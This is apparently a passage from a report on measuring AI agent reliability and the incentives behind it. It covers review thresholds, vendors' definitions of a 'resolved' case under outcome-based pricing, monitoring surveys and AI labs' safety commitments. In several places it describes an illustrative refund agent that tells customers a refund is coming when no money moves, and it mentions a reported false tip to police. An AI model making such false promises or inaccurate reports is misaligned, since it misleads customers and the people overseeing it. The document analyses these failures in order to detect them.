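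reliability = accepted share × success rate of accepted cases + reviewed share × success rate of reviewed cases

cost per case = cost of running the agent + reviewed share × cost of a review

The method then has three steps:

1. Run the agent on representative cases with known answers, and record its confidence and whether it was right.
2. On half of the cases, find the threshold that meets the target with the least review. Chatrath and colleagues aimed five percentage points above the target, because a threshold tuned on one set of cases usually does a little worse on another.
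3. Fix the threshold and apply it to the other half. The agent qualifies only if the lower 95% confidence bound on its reliability is at or above the target.

The study tested 16 agents on 750 audits of patient records. One question was whether an intensive-care patient had developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent had to find the evidence, apply the clinical standard and choose one of four verdicts, two of which meant the record didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The table shows five of the agents at a target of 76%. The first column of results comes from the half used to set the threshold, and the rest come from the other half.

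| Model | Right without review | Sent to review | Reliability with review | Lower bound | Qualified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 22.4% | 83.9% | 80.7% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | Only with every case reviewed |

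Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate on their own, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more human review because its confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.601, compared with 0.681 for Sonnet 5). Across all 16 agents, accuracy and confidence AUROC were practically unrelated, so a buyer who compares only accuracy could choose the agent that costs more to supervise.

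The other two models failed to save labour for different reasons. GLM-5.2 needed the least review and just reached the target, but with 375 test cases the margin of error was too wide to confirm that it had. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five different confidence values, and no threshold between them met the requirement.

Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge that the exact gap in review rates between two agents at a single target is unreliable. Qwen 3.7 Plus and MiniMax M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence was the better signal. Yet 62% of Qwen's cases needed review, compared with 34% of MiniMax's, because Qwen's nearest available threshold overshot the target by 11 points.

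A larger weakness is that no clinician reviewed the cases in the study. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that reviewers get 90% of the cases sent to them right. Sonnet 5 would still qualify if reviewers got only 68% right, but GPT-5.4 would need 81%. The true figure could well be below 90%, since the cases sent to review are often the hard ones and tired reviewers tend to approve what they see. None of these policies can be more reliable than the reviewers. At a target of 85%, every agent needed people to review more than 90% of its cases, so little labour would be saved.

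Careless review could make the refund agent less reliable, because 4,900 of the 6,300 runs that its judge flags are already correct. By the same formula, if reviewers get 90% of flagged runs right, reliability rises from 98% to only 98.8%. Reaching 99% would take reviewers who are right about 94% of the time. If they are right less than 78% of the time, the shop would do better with no review. It should therefore measure its reviewers' accuracy, perhaps with planted errors, before it pays for more reviewers.

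### What organisations report spending

Splunk, a monitoring company owned by Cisco, surveyed 2,050 IT and engineering professionals in ten countries for its *State of Observability 2026*. Observability costs more than the infrastructure it monitors in 57% of their organisations, and half had received a surprise bill for monitoring data during the year, according to *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026). *AI agents drive up telemetry costs, complicate network observability* (Dubie, 2026) adds that 55% can't accurately control their AI expenses.

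The 57% covers the monitoring of all kinds of computer systems, so it is weak evidence of what companies spend on agents. The refund agent shows that such a ratio is plausible, since judging and reviewing its runs costs almost as much as the $30,000 limit on its model use. But a company can have a large observability bill without checking its agent's work, because much of the money may pay for storing logs that nobody grades. In the same survey, 85% of respondents considered it important to see when a model invents an answer, but only 58% said they could reliably catch it.

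Ownership is also unsettled, with 38% of respondents saying their organisation hadn't decided whether a misbehaving agent belongs to the data science, infrastructure or security team. This affects the budget as well as the response to incidents, because a team is unlikely to ask for money to monitor an agent it doesn't consider its own. *Avoid the hidden costs of AI agents* (Gibson, 2026) reports Cisco's broader conclusion that companies are deploying agents faster than they are learning to monitor them.

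Grafana Labs, a second supplier of monitoring tools, surveyed 300 IT and engineering decision-makers for *The State of Observability, 2026* (2026). Of these, 78% had increased observability spending in the past year and 73% expected another increase. About half cited suppliers' price rises as a reason, so some of the extra money went to higher prices rather than more monitoring. Both surveys come from companies that benefit when customers see a growing need for monitoring.

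No company appears to have published an audited figure for the share of its AI budget it spends on evaluation. Companies usually report research and development as one total, and the cost of evaluation is spread across salaries, model bills and cloud services. Any claim about what companies typically spend on evaluating agents is therefore an estimate.

### What AI laboratories have promised

OpenAI made the most specific promise in July 2023, when it pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new Superalignment team over four years. The team was to find ways to control AI systems much more intelligent than people, so the pledge covered research and not product monitoring.

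In May 2024, the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI, and the company dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests.

The pledge would have been hard to check even if OpenAI had kept it, because the company did not publish how much computing power it had or how much the team used. The pledge was also based only on the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If the total then grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2% of it.

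In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to the risks of AI, but he gave no number. AiSeek's *Anthropic pushes next model's pre-training from November to January* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that more than 100 technical staff moved to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. The move reduced capability work if those people would otherwise have built new capabilities. However, 100 people could be a large or a small share of the company's technical staff, and monitoring is only one of their four areas.

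In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The company did this mainly to improve the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) and the quality of its alignment. It gave this work more time rather than promising it a share of the budget. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller internal research projects continued.

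The second measure is an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures can keep up. Of the three measures, this pause most directly costs the company sales.

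Amodei calls a six-week training delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a much longer pause. In *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports the group's model-based estimate that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

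The 14-day wait has a larger effect in the model. If Anthropic kept the wait as AI research became more automated, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. These forecasts are very uncertain, but the comparison is reasonable because a wait that applies to every new AI model adds up, unlike a single delay. Amodei and Lifland are also measuring different things. Six weeks can matter a lot to a company in a close race and still make little difference to when a technology arrives.

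Outsiders can't easily confirm either measure. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining some models and moved its computers to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a false claim made so publicly. That offers some protection, but only if an employee knows the schedule and is willing to take the risk.

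Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside assessors with roughly the access of an employee, who could provide better evidence. If they can see training schedules and records of internal model use, they could confirm when pretraining began and whether anyone used a new model for research before the 14 days were over. To check a promise about a share of computing power, they would also need to know the company's total computing power and have a rule for deciding which work counts toward the share.

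### When evaluation also speeds up development

That rule is hard to write because evaluation often also improves the product. Rao and colleagues argue that what a company learns from monitoring can improve the design of its systems, speed up innovation and encourage more people to adopt AI. They don't measure the effect, but the refund agent shows how it could work. When a new model comes out, a shop with a good test set can find out in a day, for less than $500, whether the model handles refunds better. Without the test set, it would have to try the model on customers or stay with the old one. Traces also show engineers which improvements would help most, and a developer can use a judge's verdicts to train the agent.

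According to Amodei, many recruits have told Anthropic that they joined because of a particular responsible practice, and the companies they turned down become more interested in adopting that practice when the recruits tell them this. If he is right, some of a laboratory's safety spending also has a different commercial benefit, which is helping it compete for staff.

These benefits are a good reason to spend more on evaluation, but they make its share of the budget almost meaningless without a definition. Suppose the shop spends $113,200 a month on its agent, with these illustrative costs:

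- $70,000 for engineers who build new features and spend 30% of their time testing them
- $15,000 for a test set and simulated tools, which serve both new features and old repairs
- $28,200 for judging and reviewing live runs

If the shop counts only the work on live runs, evaluation takes up 25% of the budget. Counting the test set and tools as well raises the share to 38%, and also counting the engineers' own testing raises it to 57%. A company could therefore more than double its reported share by counting more of its existing work as evaluation.

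The shop could count only the $28,200 it would still have to pay if it stopped developing the agent, and report the shared tests separately. It could also publish results that are harder to relabel, such as the share of planted errors that its reviewers catch. Tests that serve both purposes need care because a measure stops working well once people use it as a target. Workshop participants mentioned this observation, known as Goodhart's law, to Rao and colleagues. If the shop trains its agent to pass the refund tests, a rising score may no longer mean that more customers get their money. Part of the evaluation budget therefore has to pay for tests that the developers never see.

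## How vendors and incentives shape what is measured

Hidden tests protect an organization from its own developers' habits, but many of the figures it relies on come from people with something to gain. Agent vendors want high success rates, monitoring vendors benefit when buyers see many failures, and the organization's own managers often need a success to report.

### Sellers of agents and the resolved case

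Customer-service software has traditionally been sold per seat, with a fee for each employee who uses it. An agent that works well reduces the number of employees, so per-seat pricing cuts the seller's income as the product improves. Many sellers now charge for each case their agent resolves, which they call outcome-based pricing. In a survey by the investor ICONIQ, 23% of companies building AI products used outcome-based pricing, up from 18% six months earlier (cited in Rike and Buchanan, 2026, *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing*). OpenAI offers it to some large customers, according to The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works*.

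Under this model, the seller gains from every case that meets its definition of "resolved". The hardest cases to classify are those in which the customer reads the agent's answer and leaves without replying. Intercom and Zendesk explain their rules on their help pages, and HubSpot and Atlassian explain theirs in *Understand the customer agent* and *About customer service agent resolutions*.

| Seller | How it counts a customer who leaves without replying | Charge |
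|---|---|---|
| Intercom | As an "assumed resolution", even if the customer was frustrated | $0.99 |
| Zendesk | After 72 hours, a language model reads the conversation and decides | Only if the model judges the request resolved |
| HubSpot | As resolved after 72 hours, if the agent shared a source or performed an action | $0.50 |
| Atlassian | A language model decides whether the case was resolved | None yet |

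The kettle case would probably count as a success under all four rules. The customer reads that $40 will arrive within five working days and closes the chat. Zendesk's and Atlassian's judges would find a polite conversation with a complete answer, and they couldn't tell from the text alone that no money moved. The 72 hours would also run out before the customer had any reason to worry.

The rules differ more when the customer comes back a week later. Intercom cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, but HubSpot's status is final after 72 hours. Neither rule covers a customer who phones instead. evidueMaker (2026) points out in *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*, a post on Intercom's user forum, that a customer who switches to email or phone starts a new conversation that nothing connects to the old one.

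Intercom may also charge for a conversation when an employee steps in to correct the agent. In February 2025, bosbeest complained in *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design* that staff who saw a wrong answer would correct it before the customer could ask for a person, and that Intercom billed these cases as assumed resolutions. Under Intercom's current rules, the charge still stands when an employee joins if the agent has answered and the customer hasn't asked for more help.

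Vendors also change their definitions of a resolution. An earlier version of HubSpot's help page excluded any conversation that the agent handed to an employee within 72 hours. By August 2026, only hand-offs triggered by the customer led to exclusion, so HubSpot's resolution rate could rise without any change in the agent. Zendesk made its definition stricter. Under its older rules, a model checked whether the bot's response was relevant, and some automatic email replies needed only 72 hours of silence to count as resolutions. Since May 2026, the model has had to confirm that the agent satisfactorily resolved the request.

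Vendors have made fair criticisms of one another's billing metrics. In April 2026, Zendesk accused unnamed rivals of counting abandoned chats as resolved. Fin's *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate*, published by Intercom's agent business, says that a vendor whose AI grades its own billed work has an "inherent conflict of interest". Intercom does charge for chats in which the customer stops replying, and Zendesk does bill according to its own AI's evaluations. In November 2026, Zendesk extended this approach with plans that have no seat fees. Customers set a budget for outcomes, and Zendesk evaluates each one, according to AIFind's *Zendesk Outcome AI* (2026).

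### How 80% becomes 48%

Suppose an agent receives 1,000 conversations and passes 300 of them to staff. The seller leaves those 300 out of its calculation. Of the other 700, 560 meet its definition of resolved, so it reports a resolution rate of 80%. The buyer then audits the 560 and finds that 84 of the customers still had their problem. (All the figures in this example are illustrative.)

| Calculation | Result | Meaning |
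|---|---|---|
| 560 ÷ 700 | 80% | Counted as resolved, among cases the agent kept |
| 476 ÷ 700 | 68% | Actually solved, among cases the agent kept |
| 560 ÷ 1,000 | 56% | Counted as resolved, among all cases |
| 476 ÷ 1,000 | 48% | Actually solved, among all cases |

Both figures are accurate. The 68% measures how well the agent handles the cases it keeps, while the 48% measures how much of the whole workload it takes off the staff, which a buyer needs to know to plan staffing. A low figure for the whole workload doesn't mean the agent did badly, since many of the 300 hand-offs may have been correct.

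At $0.99 per resolution, the buyer pays $554.40 for 560 cases, or $1.16 for each of the 476 the agent solved. This may still be cheaper than using employees. If an employee costs $4 per case, the 560 cases would have cost $2,240, so the buyer appears to save about $1,690. The saving falls to about $1,350 if all 84 unsolved cases come back to employees.

In this example, 15% of the "resolved" cases were unsolved. Salesforce's *Why Technical Accuracy is the Wrong Metric for Agent Success* reports a similar figure from the company's review of transcripts, in which nearly one in seven interactions logged as successful had failed the user. But Salesforce also counts answers that were too slow, too wordy or too hard to verify as failures, so its figure covers more than unsolved cases.

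Other buyers may find far fewer false resolutions. One person who replied to evidueMaker had audited an Intercom agent that handles about 2,000 conversations a month, and typically found only a handful. In most of those, the reviewer thought the agent had answered well and the customer had ignored or disliked the answer. This was one user's informal audit, and it relied on reading conversations, which wouldn't reveal a refund that never arrived.

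### Does paying for results improve them?

In *Outcomemaxxing* (2026), Sierra, which sells customer-service agents, argues for outcome-based pricing. It says that sellers paid per seat or for usage want to sell more of either, while a seller paid for outcomes loses money when its agent fails, so everyone in the company has a reason to make the agent work.

*Teaming Up with AI* (2026) points out that charging per token can reward an agent for being wordy, while a flat subscription can reward a seller for saving money with lower-quality answers. According to *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (2026), a user who gets a bad result can't tell whether it was bad luck or a deliberate cut in quality. Economists call this problem moral hazard, and paying for performance is the usual remedy.

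In April 2026, HubSpot switched from charging $1.00 for every conversation to charging $0.50 for every resolved one. Under the old pricing, it earned as much from a useless conversation as from a useful one. At the 65% resolution rate that the company reported, the change would cut a buyer's average price per conversation from $1.00 to about $0.33.

Outcome-based pricing rewards only the outcomes the seller counts. The table shows how much a seller that earns $0.99 per assumed resolution would gain from three changes to its agent if the customer never returns to the same conversation.

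| Change | Extra income per case |
|---|---|
| The agent solves a case that it used to pass to staff | $0.99 |
| The agent makes a false promise in a case that it used to pass to staff | $0.99 |
| The agent makes a real refund where it used to make a false promise | $0 |

The seller therefore has a strong reason to reduce hand-offs but almost no direct reason to repair silent failures. Sierra would answer that disappointed buyers leave, which is true if they find out about the failures. Per-seat pricing gives the seller no direct payment for any of the three changes, so outcome-based pricing is still better for visible failures. Whether it is also better for silent failures depends on the buyer's own checks.

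Sellers also have costs to control. Rike and Buchanan report that Intercom first charged $0.99 per resolution when it expected each one to cost $1.21. A company expecting such a loss could switch to a cheaper model, and if the extra failures were silent, the buyer's bill would not change. Intercom's costs later fell, and there is no sign that it cut quality to lower them.

*Anytime Contracts for AI Services* explains that, in theory, the cheapest contract that motivates a seller to do its best over a fixed period pays one large sum only if every task succeeds. This would hardly work for refunds. An agent that succeeds 98% of the time has only a 13% chance of completing 100 refunds in a row (0.98¹⁰⁰), so even a very good seller would seldom get paid. Paying for each successful task is more practical.

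Inspection is a better way to strengthen such a contract. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) shows that a buyer can remove the moral hazard completely if it can afford to inspect and the inspection reveals which model the seller used. A shop can't usually see the model, but it can inspect the results. If it paid for 56,000 resolutions a month and 15% were false, it would overpay by about $8,300. Having employees read 200 randomly chosen resolutions at $4 each would cost $800 and give an estimated false share of between about 11% and 21%. The audit pays for itself if the contract lets the shop recover the overpayment.

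The forum thread contains a practical method for the other half of the audit:

1. Export every conversation that the seller counted as resolved, with the customer's identity and the time.
2. Export all contacts by email, phone and other channels.
3. Match the two lists by customer, and flag anyone who made contact again within 72 hours and within seven days.
4. Read a sample of the matches to separate returning problems from new ones.
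5. For refunds, compare the conversations with the payment records as well.

Contracts can also define the outcome properly from the start. Sierra agrees on criteria with each customer and usually doesn't charge for cases that go to a person. The refund shop could agree to pay only when the refund appears in the payment records. But Sierra concedes that outcome-based pricing works only when the agent acts largely on its own and both sides can tell that it caused the result. *Teaming Up with AI* also warns that if a few sellers come to dominate the market, only large customers will be able to negotiate such terms.

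### Sellers of monitoring tools

Companies that sell monitoring, such as Splunk and Grafana Labs, gain when buyers believe that agents fail often and that buyers can't detect the failures themselves. Vendors that charge by data volume also gain when customers store more data, whether or not anyone evaluates it.

These sellers are most tempted to report the number of problems found. The illustrative anomaly detector from the section on automatic checks flagged 11,000 of the refund agent's runs a month, of which only 1,200 had failed. A seller could truthfully advertise "11,000 potential issues detected". Recall can also mislead when quoted without the false-alarm rate, because a detector that flags everything has a recall of 100%.

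Coverage, the share of interactions that are scored, is another measure that can make a vendor's product look better than it is. Fin's site promotes an AI-based quality score that covers five times as many interactions as customer satisfaction surveys. The wider coverage is useful if the scores are accurate, but the coverage figure doesn't show whether they are.

On Intercom's forum, evidueMaker disclosed that they were exploring a product to audit the agent's billable outcomes, and another participant used the thread to promote a tool for flagging risky replies. Intercom's own rules confirm the gap they describe, but their commercial interest is a reason to be careful with any estimate they give of its size.

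Buyers have little independent help in choosing monitoring tools. At Rao and colleagues' workshops, one participant asked whether commercial tools existed and then asked, "Has anyone assessed them?" A buyer can test the tools itself by giving each one the same set of traces, some with known failures, and counting the missed failures and false alarms.

### Managers who need a success

The manager who bought the agent and the company that sold it may both prefer a loose definition of "resolved." This definition slightly raises the bill for the manager's company, but it also raises the success rate that the manager presents to the board.

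For about a decade, the standard measure in customer service was the deflection rate, the share of requests that a bot handles before a person steps in. Info-Tech Research Group reports that chief information officers have stopped trusting it because a deflected request may not have been resolved. The measure does suit a manager who wants to cut staff costs, since a customer who gives up counts the same as one who got help. One experienced user wrote on the Intercom forum that deflection mattered more than resolution in a business where over half of cases came from user errors or unread documentation. The user still thought the resolutions were worth auditing because of what they cost.

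How well agents appear to work in a survey also depends partly on the respondents' positions. In Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox* (2026), 77% of technical leaders reported that their organisation had rolled back an agent, compared with 69% of business leaders. In retail, top executives were 2.3 times as likely as the vice presidents and directors below them to say that most pilots were succeeding. Executives may not hear about failures, or they may judge success by different results.

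Managers can make results look better without lying, by choosing the most favorable of several reasonable measures. Committing to a measure before the agent goes live, as Wu did with the observer's launch conditions, removes that choice.

### Sinch's survey and the 81%

Sinch found that the best-governed companies roll back more agents, a result that shows how hard sponsored surveys are to interpret, even with large samples. According to Sinch's *About “The AI Production Paradox” research* (2026), an independent panel supplied 2,527 decision-makers in January 2026, all from organisations with at least 1,000 employees that used or planned to use AI in customer communications. Sinch paid for the research but had no part in recruiting the respondents, whose answers are self-reported.

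The well-known 74% figure in Sinch's *Production is where the real story starts* (2026) is the share of organisations with an agent in production that have rolled one back or shut one down. Of the 2,527 respondents, 62% had reached production, so the figure represents roughly 1,160 organisations, or 46% of the whole sample.

The survey asked whether the organisation had *ever* rolled back an agent because of a governance failure. The most common reason was a leak of personal or other customer data (31%), followed by invented answers or risk to the brand (about 21%). Like VentureBeat's 50%, the 74% is a share of companies, so it does not measure how often agents fail.

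The figure was 81% among organisations that described their guardrails as fully mature. Sinch favours the explanation that better monitoring reveals failures other companies miss. Two hypothetical years at the refund shop show how this could easily happen.

| | Silent failures per month | Recall of the shop's checks | Failures found |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 2,000 | 30% | 600 |
| Second year | 1,500 | 80% | 1,200 |

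The agent improved by 25%, but the number of failures on the manager's chart doubled. If the company punished the team for that increase, the team would learn to look for failures less carefully.

Exposure could produce the same pattern, because companies with more agents, or riskier ones, have more reason to build strong governance and more chances to need a rollback. If each agent had an independent 30% chance of a rollback, 30% of companies with one agent would report a rollback, compared with 76% of companies with four (1 − 0.7⁴), even if all companies monitored equally well.

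A company may also build strict controls only after leaking customer data, and a year later it will truthfully report both a rollback and mature guardrails. Some companies may roll back more often because they have rules for doing so, while others leave a faulty agent running.

Sinch's results by industry are inconclusive. In financial services, each step up in guardrail maturity doubled an organisation's likelihood of being at the most advanced stage of deployment, which fits the exposure explanation. Yet the sector's rollback rate was 69%, below average. Technology companies, which presumably monitor at least as well as anyone, had the lowest rate, at 66%. That is weak evidence against the idea that good monitoring explains high rates, though these companies may also have better agents.

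Detection probably explains part of the 81%, but the survey can't show how much. A better survey would record how many agents each company runs, when it built its guardrails, and whether its own monitoring or a customer found the failure first. If monitoring is the reason, mature companies should learn of fewer failures from customers.

Sinch's commercial interest is clearest in its claim that satisfaction with communications infrastructure, which it sells, is the best predictor of success with AI agents. The evidence is a correlation of 0.52 between that satisfaction and *confidence* in deployment, the strongest among 4,656 pairs of variables. Both are opinions from the same person, so someone who is generally cheerful about work will score high on both. Confidence is also a poor sign of success in Sinch's own data, where 75% of confident respondents had experienced a rollback, almost the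 same as the average.

### Names and denominators

A measure's name can lead readers to think it shows more than it does. Zendesk calls a conversation that fails its model's check a "contained resolution". It doesn't charge for these, but a manager who added up every kind of "resolution" on a report would include conversations that Zendesk's own model had rejected.

The denominator, the total behind a percentage, can change a claim even more. Artificial Analysis, an independent AI testing firm, publishes a "hallucination rate" that covers only the questions a model did not answer correctly. The rate is the share of those questions on which the model gave a wrong answer rather than a response such as "I don't know". The table compares two invented models on 1,000 questions.

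| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 900 | 400 |
| Wrong answers | 60 | 120 |
| Declined to answer | 40 | 480 |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 60% | 20% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 6% | 12% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 6% | 23% |

Model A's "hallucination rate" of 60% is three times as high as Model B's, but Model A gives half as many wrong answers. Someone who read the 60% as "this model makes things up most of the time" would choose the wrong model for many jobs. The measure is still a good way to show what a model does at the limit of its knowledge, which matters a great deal for an agent that can hand difficult cases to a person. The shop would also want to see wrong answers as a share of all questions, measured on questions like its customers'.

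The refund agent's 900 missing refunds are 0.9% of all runs, but if only 30,000 runs a month involve a promised refund, they are 3% of those. The 3% is the relevant rate for a customer who has just been promised a refund.

### Pressure, convenience and silence

Rao and colleagues' workshops help explain more broadly why organisations measure the wrong things or withhold the results. Participants described developers who "move fast and break things" even where mistakes have serious consequences. Rao and colleagues also cite research that links competition for market share and users' attention to a race to the bottom.

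Participants named two obstacles that remain even when an organisation wants to monitor well. One is Goodhart's law. For example, a seller that targeted a high resolution rate could reach it by making the button for a human agent harder to find. The other is the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data is easy to get rather than where the answer is likely to be. This would explain why so many definitions of resolution depend on the conversation and the customer's silence, since the seller already has both in its own system, while the payment records belong to somebody else.

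Participants also said that companies lack incentives to report incidents and that much of the relevant information is proprietary. Drawing on published research, Rao and colleagues add that legal exposure and trade secrets discourage disclosure. One participant asked how anyone could trust companies to monitor their own compliance when so many compliance failures occur.

These remarks don't show how common the problems are, but they are consistent with what the vendors' own rules show. A vendor's figures can be too high without any bad faith if it counts only what its system can detect and leaves the buyer to look for the rest.

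### Companies that publish their failures

Some sellers publish results that hurt them. Anthropic explained in detail how its checks missed weeks of degraded answers in 2025, and in October 2026 it disclosed the false tip to the Philadelphia police, which nobody outside the company had noticed. Salesforce, which sells agents, reported that nearly one in seven of its apparent successes had failed the user. Intercom says on its help page that it charges for a frustrated customer who simply leaves.

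A seller can benefit from disclosing failures, because buyers who learn of them from the seller may trust its other figures more. An open definition also protects the seller in a dispute over the bill. But published failures are only a selection, so a company with many published incidents is not necessarily less reliable than one with none. Assuming that it is would punish disclosure, and better detection could easily be mistaken for worse performance, as Sinch's 81% illustrates.

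Independent testers provide a different kind of check because their income doesn't depend on a particular model doing well. Epoch AI, for example, found that none of six leading models met its standard for employees, a result that a seller would have little reason to advertise. But such testers use their own tasks, so a business that deploys an agent still has to test it itself.

### Questions for any reliability claim

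A buyer, a journalist or a board member can put these questions to anyone who presents a figure for how well an agent works:

- What counts as a success, and how does the figure treat a customer who never replies?
- What is the denominator? Ask for the raw counts, including hand-offs, abandoned conversations and runs without a trace.
- Has the definition changed since the last figure?
- Who decides whether a case succeeded, and does that party earn more if it did?
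- Did anyone check the records that the agent was supposed to change, or only the conversation?
- How long after the conversation does the count close, and could the customer have noticed a failure by then?
- What share of planted failures did the monitoring catch, and what share of good runs did it flag?
- How many agents, runs and months does the figure cover?
- For a survey, who paid for it, what do they sell, and who answered?
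- What is the worst failure of the past year, and who found it first?
- May the buyer audit a random sample and recover the charge for cases that the agent did not solve?
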